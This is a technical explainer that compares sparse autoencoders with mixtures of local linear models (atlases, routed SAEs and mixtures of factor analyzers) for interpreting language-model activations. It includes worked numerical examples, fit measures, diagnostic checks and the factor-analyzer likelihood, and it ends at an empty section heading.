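# Mixtures of local linear models as alternatives to one global feature dictionary

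## Global dictionaries and local linear models

A mixture of local linear models describes a complicated cloud of points by dividing the space into regions and fitting a linear model in each. The method is old in statistics, but interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks represent and process information, have recently begun applying it to the internal states of large language models. It is an alternative to their usual approach, which describes all of those states with one large dictionary of directions.

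A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it holds a vector of d numbers for each token, called the token's activation, x. In GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, d is 768, and in the recent Gemma 4 26B-A4B it is 2,816. Activations carry a lot of information, but it is hard to extract. A simple linear transformation can recover a word's part of speech from its activation, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position*. But single neurons tend to be polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things, so reading an activation one entry at a time reveals little. Researchers therefore look for other ways to split x into parts that a person can understand one by one.

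Superposition is the usual explanation for why neurons are hard to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets it out in full. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives each feature its own direction and those directions are only nearly perpendicular. The overlap makes features interfere with each other, but this does little harm as long as only a few are active at once.

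Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives an example with five features in a plane, whose directions form a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto one of them returns 1.31, because interference from the neighbour adds 0.31. Far more features can fit with little interference in high dimensions, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension d. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data, but noted that it was unclear how much of the detail would carry over to real networks.

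### The TopK sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, a second network can try to learn the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is such a network. The TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought to large language models, consists of two lines:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b$$

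The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation x and multiplies the result by a matrix with m rows, one for each feature, to produce m scores. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results and b. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to minimize the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. Earlier SAEs achieved sparsity by penalizing the size of the scores, which also shrank the scores that mattered. TopK lets the researcher set the number of active features directly.

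The dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) used a standard width of 24,576 features for GPT-2 small, or 32 per dimension, and Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. To label a feature, a researcher looks for what its high-scoring tokens have in common, such as "Arabic text". Researchers disagree about how useful the labelled features are. Peng and colleagues grant that simple baselines beat SAEs at detecting or steering towards a concept chosen beforehand, but defend SAEs as a way of finding concepts nobody had thought to look for.

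The dictionary is global, so feature 512 has the same direction whether the token comes from a contract or a poem. A researcher can therefore compare the feature's score across the two.

### Charts, atlases and routers

A local linear model assigns an activation x to a region, approximates x by the region's centre, and corrects that approximation with a few directions specific to that region. The region, together with its centre and its own coordinates or dictionary, is called a chart, and a set of charts that together cover the activations is called an atlas. Both terms come from geometry, where charts are flat maps that cover a curved surface. An atlas in geometry also has rules for converting coordinates wherever two charts overlap. Atlases of activations often lack such rules, though Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, estimates them between neighbouring charts.

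A router is a function that assigns an activation to a chart. It may pick the chart with the nearest centroid (the chart's centre), or it may be a trained network. Some routers spread an activation over several charts with weights, but the formula is easiest to read with one chart. In the table, f_i is the direction of feature i, S is the set of K active features, and w_{k,j} is direction j of the R directions in chart k.

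| | Global dictionary (TopK SAE) | Local linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $x \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} z_i f_i$ | $x \approx \mu_k + \sum_{j=1}^{R} z_j w_{k,j}$ |
| Choice for each activation | K features out of m | one chart k |
| Starting point | one offset b for all activations | the centroid μ_k of the chart |
| Directions | one list for all activations | a separate list for each chart |

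In an invented example, an SAE with four features, two of which may be active, encodes the three-dimensional activation x = (4, 3, 0.5). The feature directions are f₁ = (1, 0, 0), f₂ = (0, 1, 0), f₃ = (0, 0, 1) and f₄ = (0.6, 0, −0.8). The offset is zero and each row of the encoder equals the matching feature direction, so the scores of x are 4, 3, 0.5 and 2. TopK keeps the two highest-scoring features, f₁ and f₂, and the reconstruction is 4f₁ + 3f₂ = (4, 3, 0), with a squared error of 0.25.

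The atlas in this example has two charts with one direction each. Chart 1 has its centroid at (3.4, 2.2, 0.4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Chart 2 has its centroid at (0, 2.2, 3.4) and the direction (0, 0.8, 0.6). The activation is closest to the centroid of chart 1, and subtracting that centroid from it leaves (0.6, 0.8, 0.1). Projecting this difference onto the chart's direction gives a coordinate of 1, so the reconstruction is (3.4, 2.2, 0.4) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4, 3, 0.4), with a squared error of 0.01. Both models store twelve numbers for decoding, but the atlas fits better here because its charts were chosen to suit the example.

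A second activation, y = (0.2, 3, 4), shows a drawback of the atlas. The SAE reconstructs y as 3f₂ + 4f₃ = (0, 3, 4). Feature f₂ has a score of 3 on both x and y, which reflects something they have in common. The atlas assigns y to chart 2, where its coordinate is 1, the same as x's coordinate in chart 1. This match doesn't show that x and y are similar, because the two coordinates measure movement along different directions from different centres.

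### A sparse autoencoder is also made of linear pieces

It would be natural to conclude that one method is linear and the other piecewise linear. In fact both are piecewise linear. Suppose the active set S stays fixed. TopK then does no more than multiply the scores by a diagonal matrix P_S, which has ones for the features in S and zeros elsewhere, and the whole autoencoder becomes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,P_S\,W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,(x - b) + b$$

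For a fixed active set, the SAE is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. The SAE in the example returns (x₁, x₂, 0) for every activation on which f₁ and f₂ have the two highest scores. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) observed this property in *Projecting Assumptions*, and Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) worked out the geometry of the pieces in *SplInterp*. Each possible active set has its own region, bounded by flat faces, where the affine map has rank at most K. Four features taken two at a time allow six active sets. A dictionary of 24,576 features with K = 32 allows about 10¹⁰⁵, but nearly all of them will never occur.

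So an SAE also has pieces, far more of them than any atlas. Its pieces share directions, while each chart in an atlas has its own. In the example, f₂ belongs to three of the six active sets and has the same direction in all three.

Sharing one dictionary across regions restricts how well an SAE can fit each region. Budd and colleagues proved that, for any given division of the space, the most accurate affine model of a given rank places a centroid at the mean of each region and adds the region's leading principal components, which are the directions along which its points vary most. An SAE cannot in general choose these centroids and components separately for each region. On 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters, their TopK SAEs had a lower error than replacing each point by its cluster's mean, but a higher error than using the mean plus one principal component per cluster. This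 result agrees with the theorem, but the experiment is far too small to support conclusions about language models. The theorem also does not show that a practical atlas beats a practical SAE, because it compares models on the same regions, and a large dictionary has too many active sets for an atlas to store a separate basis for each. Whether an atlas or an SAE fits better for a given number of parameters has to be tested empirically.

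Budd and colleagues also make clear that the better fit has a drawback, since coordinate j in one region is semantically unrelated to coordinate j in another.

The pieces also have different shapes. Moving an activation twice as far from b in the same direction doubles all its scores and leaves their order unchanged, so a TopK SAE of the form given above keeps it in the same piece. The SAE's pieces are therefore cones that spread out from b. This fits Hindupur and colleagues' finding that TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions. Charts have positions, so an atlas can put one chart close to the origin and another far out along the same line.

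### Measures of fit

Comparisons of these models often use L0, the number of features active on one activation, usually averaged over many tokens. For a TopK SAE, L0 is K, or slightly less if some of the retained scores are zero. An atlas that uses one chart at a time has R active coordinates, or R + 1 under the convention that also counts the centroid.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared distance between x and x̂. In the example it is 0.145 for the SAE and 0.025 for the atlas. Raw values do not travel well between models, or even between layers of one model, because later layers tend to have larger activations, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes. Dividing the total squared error by the error of always predicting the mean activation removes the scale. One minus that ratio is the fraction of variance explained:

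$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

For the two activations above, it comes to 0.978 for the SAE and 0.996 for the atlas. Papers define this measure slightly differently. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the variance of the error in the numerator, so any error that is the same on every activation doesn't count. With that formula, the SAE in the example scores 0.989. Comparing figures from two papers therefore requires checking which definition each used.

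Loss recovered measures how replacing activations with their reconstructions affects the language model's predictions. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes measuring it with three runs over the same text, using the original activations, the reconstructions, and activations set to zero. Each run yields a loss L, which is low when the model predicts the next token well.

$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{reconstructed}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}$$

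A score of 1 means the reconstruction does no damage, and 0 means it is no better than deleting the activation. This scale makes reconstructions look better than they are, because deleting a whole layer's activations wrecks the model and almost any reconstruction improves on that. The 16-million-feature SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 0.982 on GPT-4, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

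Good scores on all four measures do not guarantee a good explanation. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, treats the balance of sparsity and accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, and notes that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything with a single active feature while explaining nothing. An atlas can fail in the same way. With one chart for each activation, it would need no directions and would have zero error on the data it had memorised.

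### Three families and one trade

Local linear models of activations come in three main families. A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) treats each chart as a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a few directions of variation, and routes each activation by the probability that each chart produced it. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fits MFAs to two language models. A local PCA atlas, such as Javidnia's, clusters the activations, then computes principal components within each cluster. A routed SAE, such as the Switch SAE of Mudide and colleagues, divides its inputs between several smaller autoencoders called experts. It is something of a hybrid, because active sets within one expert share a dictionary, but different experts have separate dictionaries.

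All three achieve their fit with features that are harder to compare across the whole space. With a global dictionary, someone who wants to know how often a model represents negation can count the activations of one feature, provided that the dictionary has such a feature. With an atlas, they must first establish which direction in each chart, if any, corresponds to negation. The router adds a separate difficulty, because the choice of chart is part of the description of x. If nobody can say why x went to that chart, the local coordinates explain only the rest of the description. Any improvement in reconstruction at an equal budget should therefore be weighed against both difficulties.

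Recent studies tend to report the gains from local dictionaries before anyone has measured the drawbacks. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) studied Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a language model whose router sends each token to eight of 128 expert networks. They gave each expert a small dictionary and, for each token, used only the dictionaries of the experts the router had selected. At one layer, this explained 0.518 of the variance in the experts' outputs. A control with equally many parameters, whose dictionaries ignored which expert had run, explained 0.481. Shuffling the pairing of experts and dictionaries from one text sequence to the next lowered the figure to 0.387. Some of the advantage arises simply because each expert can write only to a limited part of the activation space. Bistras and Johnson have not yet tested whether the features are interpretable to humans or how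 often separate dictionaries learned the same feature.

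## Deciding whether the activations call for local models

Local models suit activations that fall into distinct regimes, where only one regime holds at a time and each has its own kinds of variation. If the activations freely combine many independent concepts, a global dictionary is a better fit. We can see how much this matters by counting the parts each model needs.

Suppose a language model represents 1,000 concepts, each with its own direction, and any 10 of them may be active together at varying strengths. A global dictionary needs 1,000 directions, and the same list covers every combination, including those that never appeared in training. A chart of rank 10, meaning one with ten local directions, can hold only one combination exactly, because each combination spans a different ten-dimensional subspace. The number of combinations is

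$$\binom{1000}{10} = \frac{1000!}{10!\;990!} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{23}$$

The largest mixtures that Shafran and colleagues trained have about 32,000 charts of rank 10, or one chart for every 8 × 10¹⁸ combinations. This ratio somewhat overstates the problem, since many combinations never occur and one chart can approximate several similar ones. Raising the rank doesn't solve the problem, because a single chart of rank d, the full dimension of the activations, reconstructs every activation perfectly but picks out no concepts.

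Suppose instead that the activations fall into 100 regimes, such as legal text, Python code and recipes, and that each regime varies in ten ways of its own. An atlas needs 100 charts of rank 10, which contain 100 centroids and 1,000 directions. A global dictionary can store the same 1,100 vectors, but it doesn't group the ten recipe directions or prevent them from being mixed with the Python ones. Specifying ten directions out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while specifying one chart out of 100 takes only about 7.

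Real activations probably have some of both structures. A token in a recipe can also be a plural noun or the first word of a sentence. If the model represents plurals the same way everywhere, a global dictionary needs only one direction for them, while an atlas must relearn that direction in each of its 100 charts.

### Clusters in real activations

The evidence for clusters is older than the use of SAEs on language models. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied BERT and ERNIE, two early language models whose activations mostly lie in a narrow cone. Within the cone they found isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds, which are smooth and possibly curved shapes such as a line, a circle or the surface of a sphere. They argued that the space is isotropic, meaning alike in all directions, when viewed locally. *Where A Small Language Model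 Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) extends the result to sentence embeddings. Subtracting each cluster's mean made these almost perfectly isotropic.

These results support giving each region its own centre, but not its own small set of directions, because a truly isotropic cluster varies equally in every direction and a few directions couldn't describe it. Average cosine similarity, a common measure of isotropy, is also a weak test, because subtracting a cluster's mean brings the average similarity between its members close to zero almost whatever the cluster's shape. In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021), centring the clusters made BERT and RoBERTa almost isotropic. GPT-2 remained anisotropic, even though the similarity between random pairs of its words was then near zero.

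More recent work shows that clusters can form around a passage's final noun. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, used samples of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each ending in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all of an activation's closest neighbours came from passages ending in the same noun. By the final layers, this share had fallen to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the samples with the most nouns, still far above chance.

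Activations do cluster, but in much of the network they cluster by word. An atlas with one chart per word may fit well but reveal little more than the word itself, which is already visible in the text. Shafran and colleagues found that adding charts in Gemma-2-2B increased the number of narrow charts, each centred on a single word or pattern of words, while in Llama-3.1-8B most charts covered broad themes, even in the largest mixture.

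### How many directions a cluster needs

There is less evidence that activations within a cluster vary in only a few directions. Shafran and colleagues cite two 2025 studies for this claim, but neither establishes it for the clusters of an atlas.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance among the 1,200 nearest neighbours of individual tokens in GPT-2 medium. They used input embeddings, the fixed vectors that enter the first layer, rather than activations from inside the network. Their examples ranged from 508 components for the token "56", whose neighbours are other numbers, to 635 for the fragment "oit", whose neighbours have little in common. Random vectors needed 605 on average.

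The lowest of these values is only 16% below the random baseline. Lee and colleagues put little weight on the absolute values, which depend on the number of neighbours and the threshold. They stress instead that tokens with lower values tend to have more coherent neighbours. Even so, 508 is far more than the ten directions per chart that Shafran and colleagues used.

In the other study, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of 11 models on six scientific topics. They found that high-level semantic information lies in low-dimensional subspaces and that a linear boundary can separate the topics. This is compatible with an atlas, but a global dictionary with one direction for each topic would also make the topics linearly separable.

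Estimates of local dimension can also depend more on the sample than on the language model. Osman and colleagues used an estimator that compares an activation's distance to its kth nearest neighbour with its distance to the (k/2)th. If a sample has N activations divided equally among n words, each word has N/n of them. As long as k is below N/n, both neighbours can come from the same word, and the estimate describes how that word's activations vary with context. Once k reaches N/n, the farther neighbour has to come from another word, and the estimate begins to describe how words lie relative to each other. The switch occurs at

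$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

With 10,000 activations and k = 128, that is about 78 words. The prediction held in all eight models that Osman and colleagues tested. The mix of words in a sample can also reverse conclusions. Nouns seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions in ordinary text, but the order flipped when both samples had 25 words with 400 examples each. Osman and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Schulte and Rügamer, which found that common estimators do not track the true dimension of a representation.

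### A mixture of dictionaries with different sparsity levels

If clusters differ in dimension, a local model might give them different numbers of active directions. Li and Sarwate (2025) built such a model in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*. They hypothesize that activations form a stratified space, made of pieces of different dimension joined together, like a sheet of paper with a wire attached. The model has seven experts, each with a dictionary of 32 directions. The first expert may use 8 directions for each activation, the second 12, and so on in steps of four, up to 32 for the seventh.

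The router resembles the attention mechanism of a transformer. It multiplies the activation x by a learned matrix W_q to obtain a query vector with Q entries, and compares this query with a learned key vector k_e for each expert:

$$w_e = \mathrm{softmax}_e\!\left(\frac{(W_q x)\cdot k_e}{\sqrt{Q}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{e=1}^{7} w_e\,\hat{x}_e$$

Softmax converts the seven comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the experts' reconstructions x̂_e, so every expert contributes at least a little to every output. Training adjusts the router and the dictionaries together.

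Li and Sarwate drew 500 texts from each of six datasets: three of film reviews and one each of Amazon reviews, tweets and news articles. They fitted the mixture to last-layer activations from several language models and sorted the activations into five strata. For each stratum, they counted the principal components needed to explain 75% of its variance and calculated the average sparsity level of its experts, weighted by the router.

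| Language model | Dimension of the strata | Average sparsity level |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 5 to 15 | 19.5 to 20.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 to 16 | 11.7 to 19.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3 to 12 | 17.0 to 22.9 |

Texts from similar datasets tended to share a stratum, more clearly in the two newer models than in RoBERTa. The sparsity levels offer little support for Li and Sarwate's conclusion that activations form several local manifolds of different dimension. Equal weights on all seven experts would give an average sparsity level of 20, and all of RoBERTa's strata are within 0.7 of that. In Llama, the average was 18.4 for a stratum of dimension 2 and 19.1 for a stratum of dimension 16. A router that matched experts to local dimension should have produced a much larger difference between these two strata.

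The sample also makes clusters likely because it combines texts of different lengths and genres, and Li and Sarwate do not report fitting a single dictionary to the same activations. Unequal dimensions don't count against a global dictionary either, because pure superposition also produces a stratified space. Activations with two active concepts fill part of a plane, and those with three fill part of a three-dimensional space. These pieces meet where the strength of a concept falls to zero.

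### How sparse autoencoders represent curved concepts

Another argument for local models is that some concepts don't fit on a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) found curved arrangements of days, colours, ages and temperatures in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster towards the centre of the "Thursday" cluster, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the arrangement affects what the model does.

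A global dictionary can represent a curved concept, so curvature alone does not call for an atlas. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to span it, or four features if scores cannot be negative. Bhalla and colleagues use the term "capture" for cases where a small, fixed group of features spans the manifold's subspace and the encoder uses that group for every point on the manifold. They proved that an accurate SAE with an idealized encoder achieves capture if its dictionary contains k features that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace and the cosine similarity between any two dictionary directions is below 1/(2k − 1). For k = 3, the limit is 0.2.

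The alternative is tiling, in which different features cover different stretches of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms. In shattering, neighboring stretches activate almost entirely different features. In dilution, the active features overlap a great deal, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold. They reproduced both in synthetic data made by adding points from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs with 512 features came closest to capture with about four active features, shattered the shapes with fewer, and moved into dilution with more.

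SAEs trained on Llama activations were in the diluted state. Bhalla and colleagues tried five types of SAE, with 64 to 256 active features, and reconstructed each manifold from a growing set of features, adding the most useful first. The reconstructions kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions. On the manifold for calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the final digit, each active for every tenth year, and others for the decade.

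A global dictionary can thus represent a manifold by tiling it, but it spends extra features to do so. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how large this cost could become. They treat training as the division of N features among concepts. If concept i occurs with probability p_i and contributes a loss of L_i(n_i) when it has n_i features, the best division minimizes

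$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

An SAE needs only one feature for a concept with a single direction, but it can keep using more features for a manifold because finer tiles keep reducing the loss. Suppose that the frequency of the ith most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each concept falls as n^−β when n features represent it. If β is greater than α, the number of concepts that the SAE finds grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds five times as many concepts. In one numerical simulation, where the most common concept was a manifold and all the others had one direction each, the manifold took 97 million of the 100 million features, so the dictionary covered only 3 million concepts.

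SAEs trained on synthetic shapes gave a more reassuring result. They did use thousands of features on hollow spheres, with β around 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which Michaud and colleagues consider more realistic, adding features stopped helping at about two per dimension, one for each sign. Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowding in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and found few features with nearly identical directions. Together, the two studies show that real SAEs use more features on manifolds than they need to, but not that this prevents them from finding rarer concepts.

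Tiling also makes interpretation harder. A researcher who looks at one tile may see "years ending in 7" and not realise that it is part of a representation of the calendar. Bhalla and colleagues grouped tiles afterwards with an Ising model, a method from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to fire together or exclude each other. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a previously unknown one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the features' directions, as earlier work had done, did not separate the groups. Bhalla and colleagues still consider grouping tiles afterwards an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing.

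An atlas also needs several charts to cover a curved manifold, since each chart is flat. Shafran and colleagues had a language model judge whether neighbouring charts shared a theme. Of 670 charts, 61% shared one with at least one of their three nearest neighbours and 20% with all three, which suggests that many concepts extend over several charts. An advantage of the atlas is that the distance between centroids gives a first indication of which charts belong together.

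This advantage disappears when each activation is a sum of points from several manifolds, as in Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic data. If 3 of the 48 shapes were active at once, there would be 17,296 possible combinations, and each would need several charts. The choice of model therefore depends more on whether regimes exclude each other than on whether concepts are curved.

Some global models also handle curvature without tiling. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) use features that multiply two projections of the activation, and combinations of these features can describe cones and other quadratic shapes. They recovered an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year from the weights alone. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* proposes a single autoencoder with random gating and proves that the model's best solutions recover certain kinds of data spread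 over several manifolds. So poor results from a standard SAE on a curved concept are not enough to justify an atlas.

### Checks before fitting

A few quick fits on a sample of activations can show whether an atlas is worth training. The sample should limit how often each word occurs, and the researcher should hold out whole documents for testing, because tokens from one document resemble each other. Osman and colleagues' same-word fraction, the share of an activation's nearest neighbours that come from the same word, shows whether the clusters just reproduce the vocabulary. If they do, repeating the checks on the activations of one frequent word will show whether any regimes remain.

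**Local and global PCA.** The researcher divides the sample into clusters and runs PCA in each. If the centroids explain a fraction B of the total variance and R local directions explain a fraction V of the rest, the atlas explains

$$B + (1 - B)\,V$$

With B = 0.4 and V = 0.3, for example, it explains 0.58. Different structures can give the same total, so B and V should be examined separately. To test whether the clusters vary in different ways, the researcher can subtract the cluster's centroid from each activation, pool the results, and compute one set of R principal components for all clusters. If these shared components explain nearly as much variance within each cluster as the cluster's own components do, the clusters differ in position but not in how they vary. A list of centroids and one global dictionary would then be enough.

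These fractions should come from held-out activations, because PCA on too few points underestimates the dimension. Explaining 95% of the variance of a Gaussian cloud that spreads evenly over GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions takes about 973 components. Lee and colleagues got only 611 when they measured such a cloud with 1,200 neighbours per point.

A mixture of factor analyzers gives a probability density for every activation, so the researcher can fit one analyzer, then mixtures of 10, 100 and 1,000, and compare their average log density on the held-out documents. The comparison should also include single analyzers of higher rank, up to a full covariance matrix, because otherwise a mixture may score higher merely because it has more directions. If the mixtures hardly improve on the single analyzer, there is little reason to use local models. A single factor analyzer is also a useful control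 on causal benchmarks.

A large improvement is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the activations are not Gaussian, and sparse sums of global features aren't Gaussian either. For example, two concepts might have perpendicular directions, with each concept independently present on half of all tokens at a strength of about 10. The activations would then form four clusters, near (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10). Four factor analyzers would fit held-out data better than one, and the local spectra would differ because a concept's strength varies only where the concept is present. By both checks, four local models would look better than one, even though two global directions describe the data completely. Ten such concepts would form 1,024 clusters, which ten directions would still describe.

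Running the same checks on synthetic data without regimes shows how much of the improvement superposition can produce by itself. One way to make this data is to record an SAE's feature scores on real tokens, shuffle each feature's scores independently across tokens, and decode the result. This keeps the real directions and firing rates but removes any tendency of features to occur together or exclude each other. Because an SAE leaves out part of each activation, the researcher should add noise with the same covariance as the SAE's reconstruction error.

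If the mixture beats a single analyzer by as much on the shuffled data as on the real data, the charts probably reflect combinations of global features. A bigger improvement on the real data is evidence of additional structure, but not necessarily of mutually exclusive regimes, because shuffling also breaks up any manifold that the SAE had tiled. Synthetic data built from additive manifolds, like those of Bhalla and colleagues, can serve as a second control. A third dataset, with mutually exclusive regimes, can test whether the checks detect charts when they exist.

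If the same differences recur between the centroids of real clusters, they are probably global features, which one shared dictionary can represent more compactly than separate charts can. In the example with two concepts, the step from (0, 0) to (0, 10) is the same as the step from (10, 0) to (10, 10), because both add the second concept.

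## Fitting a mixture of factor analyzers

If the checks favour local models, the next step is to fit one, such as a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). An MFA learns the charts and their directions together by searching for the parameters that make the observed activations most probable. Shafran and colleagues believe they were the first to apply MFAs to language models.

### From one factor analyzer to a mixture

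Factor analysis explains the correlations between the entries of x with a few hidden variables, the factors. It assumes that a vector z of R factors comes from a standard normal distribution, and that x then follows from

$$x = Wz + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi)$$

The columns of the d × R matrix W are the loadings. The noise ε has a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ, so each entry of x has its own noise variance, and the noise is independent across entries. Any correlation between entries therefore comes from W. The covariance of x is WWᵀ + Ψ.

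PCA also finds a few important directions, but it doesn't define a proper probability density, because it treats all positions along the principal directions as equally likely (Ghahramani and Hinton, 1996, *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*). We need a density to work out which chart in the mixture an activation probably came from.

The mixture has K charts (K no longer means the number of active features, as it did for TopK). Each chart has a centroid μ_k, loadings W_k and a mixture weight π_k, which is the share of activations that it produces. The density of an activation is

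$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k), \qquad C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$$

Bayes' rule then gives the responsibility of chart k, which is the posterior probability that it produced x:

$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_{i} \pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)}$$

The local coordinates in chart k are the posterior mean of its factors:

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k)^{-1}\, W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (x - \mu_k)$$

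This resembles a projection of x − μ_k onto the loadings, except that coordinates with noisy entries count for less and the result shrinks towards zero. The coordinates depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, since rotating the loadings within their subspace leaves C_k unchanged. The rebuilt activation is the average of the charts' reconstructions, weighted by responsibility:

$$\hat x = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x)\,(\mu_k + W_k \hat z_k)$$

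### A worked example

Suppose two charts in a plane have equal mixture weights, one loading each, and a noise variance of 1 in both coordinates. The activation is x = (3, 1).

| | Chart 1 | Chart 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid μ | (0, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Loading w | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Variance along each axis | 5 and 1 | 1 and 5 |
| x − μ | (3, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Squared distance divided by variance | 9/5 + 1/1 = 2.8 | 4/1 + 1/5 = 4.2 |
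| Density at x | 0.0176 | 0.0087 |
| Responsibility | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Local coordinate ẑ | 2 × 3 / 5 = 1.2 | 2 × 1 / 5 = 0.4 |
| Reconstruction μ + wẑ | (2.4, 0) | (5, 0.8) |

The point x is 2.24 from the centroid of chart 2 and 3.16 from that of chart 1, so a nearest-centroid router would pick chart 2. The MFA gives more weight to chart 1 because that chart has high variance in the direction from its centroid to x. An ordinary projection onto chart 1 would give a coordinate of 1.5, which the posterior mean shrinks to 1.2.

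The weighted average of the two reconstructions is (3.26, 0.27), with a squared error of 0.61, compared with 1.36 for chart 1 alone and 4.04 for chart 2 alone. The average is more accurate here because the errors partly cancel. The weights only represent uncertainty about which chart produced x, so they don't mean that x contains two-thirds of one concept and one-third of another.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a study of multi-dimensional concepts in vision models, shows how much this distinction can matter. Each point in its synthetic data was the sum of four shapes from a set of 128. An MFA recovered the individual shapes' contributions with an R² (the fraction of variance explained) of only 0.38, against a ceiling of about 0.99. Choosing several of the MFA's subspaces for each point and adding their contributions raised the R² to 0.88. The MFA had learned useful subspaces but could not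 combine them, because it assumes that one chart produced each point. The method that adds subspaces drops this assumption, so it is no longer an MFA.

### Why low rank makes the likelihood affordable

Evaluating a Gaussian density requires the inverse and the determinant of its covariance matrix. For Gemma-2-2B, where d is 2,304, factorizing one full covariance matrix takes about d³/3, or 4 billion, multiplications, and evaluating the density at each activation then takes another 5 million. With 32,000 charts, the covariance matrices alone would have 85 billion parameters, many times more than the language model has.

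Low rank avoids most of this. The Woodbury identity and the matrix determinant lemma reduce both calculations to a small R × R matrix, M_k:

$$M_k = I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k$$

$$C_k^{-1} = \Psi^{-1} - \Psi^{-1} W_k M_k^{-1} W_k^\top \Psi^{-1}, \qquad \log\det C_k = \log\det M_k + \log\det \Psi$$

In the example, M_k is the single number 1 + 2² = 5 for both charts. For chart 1, the squared length of x − μ is 10, so the identity gives 10 − 6²/5 = 10 − 7.2 = 2.8, the value in the table.

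At rank 10, evaluating one chart takes about d(R + 1), or 25,000, multiplications per activation, roughly 200 times fewer than with a full matrix. Inverting M_k takes about a thousand more, but only once per training step. For 32,000 charts and 100 million activations, one training pass with gradients takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A processor that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 80 minutes, although moving the data through memory could slow it down. The fitted mixture has about 810 million parameters.

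### Expectation-maximization and gradient descent

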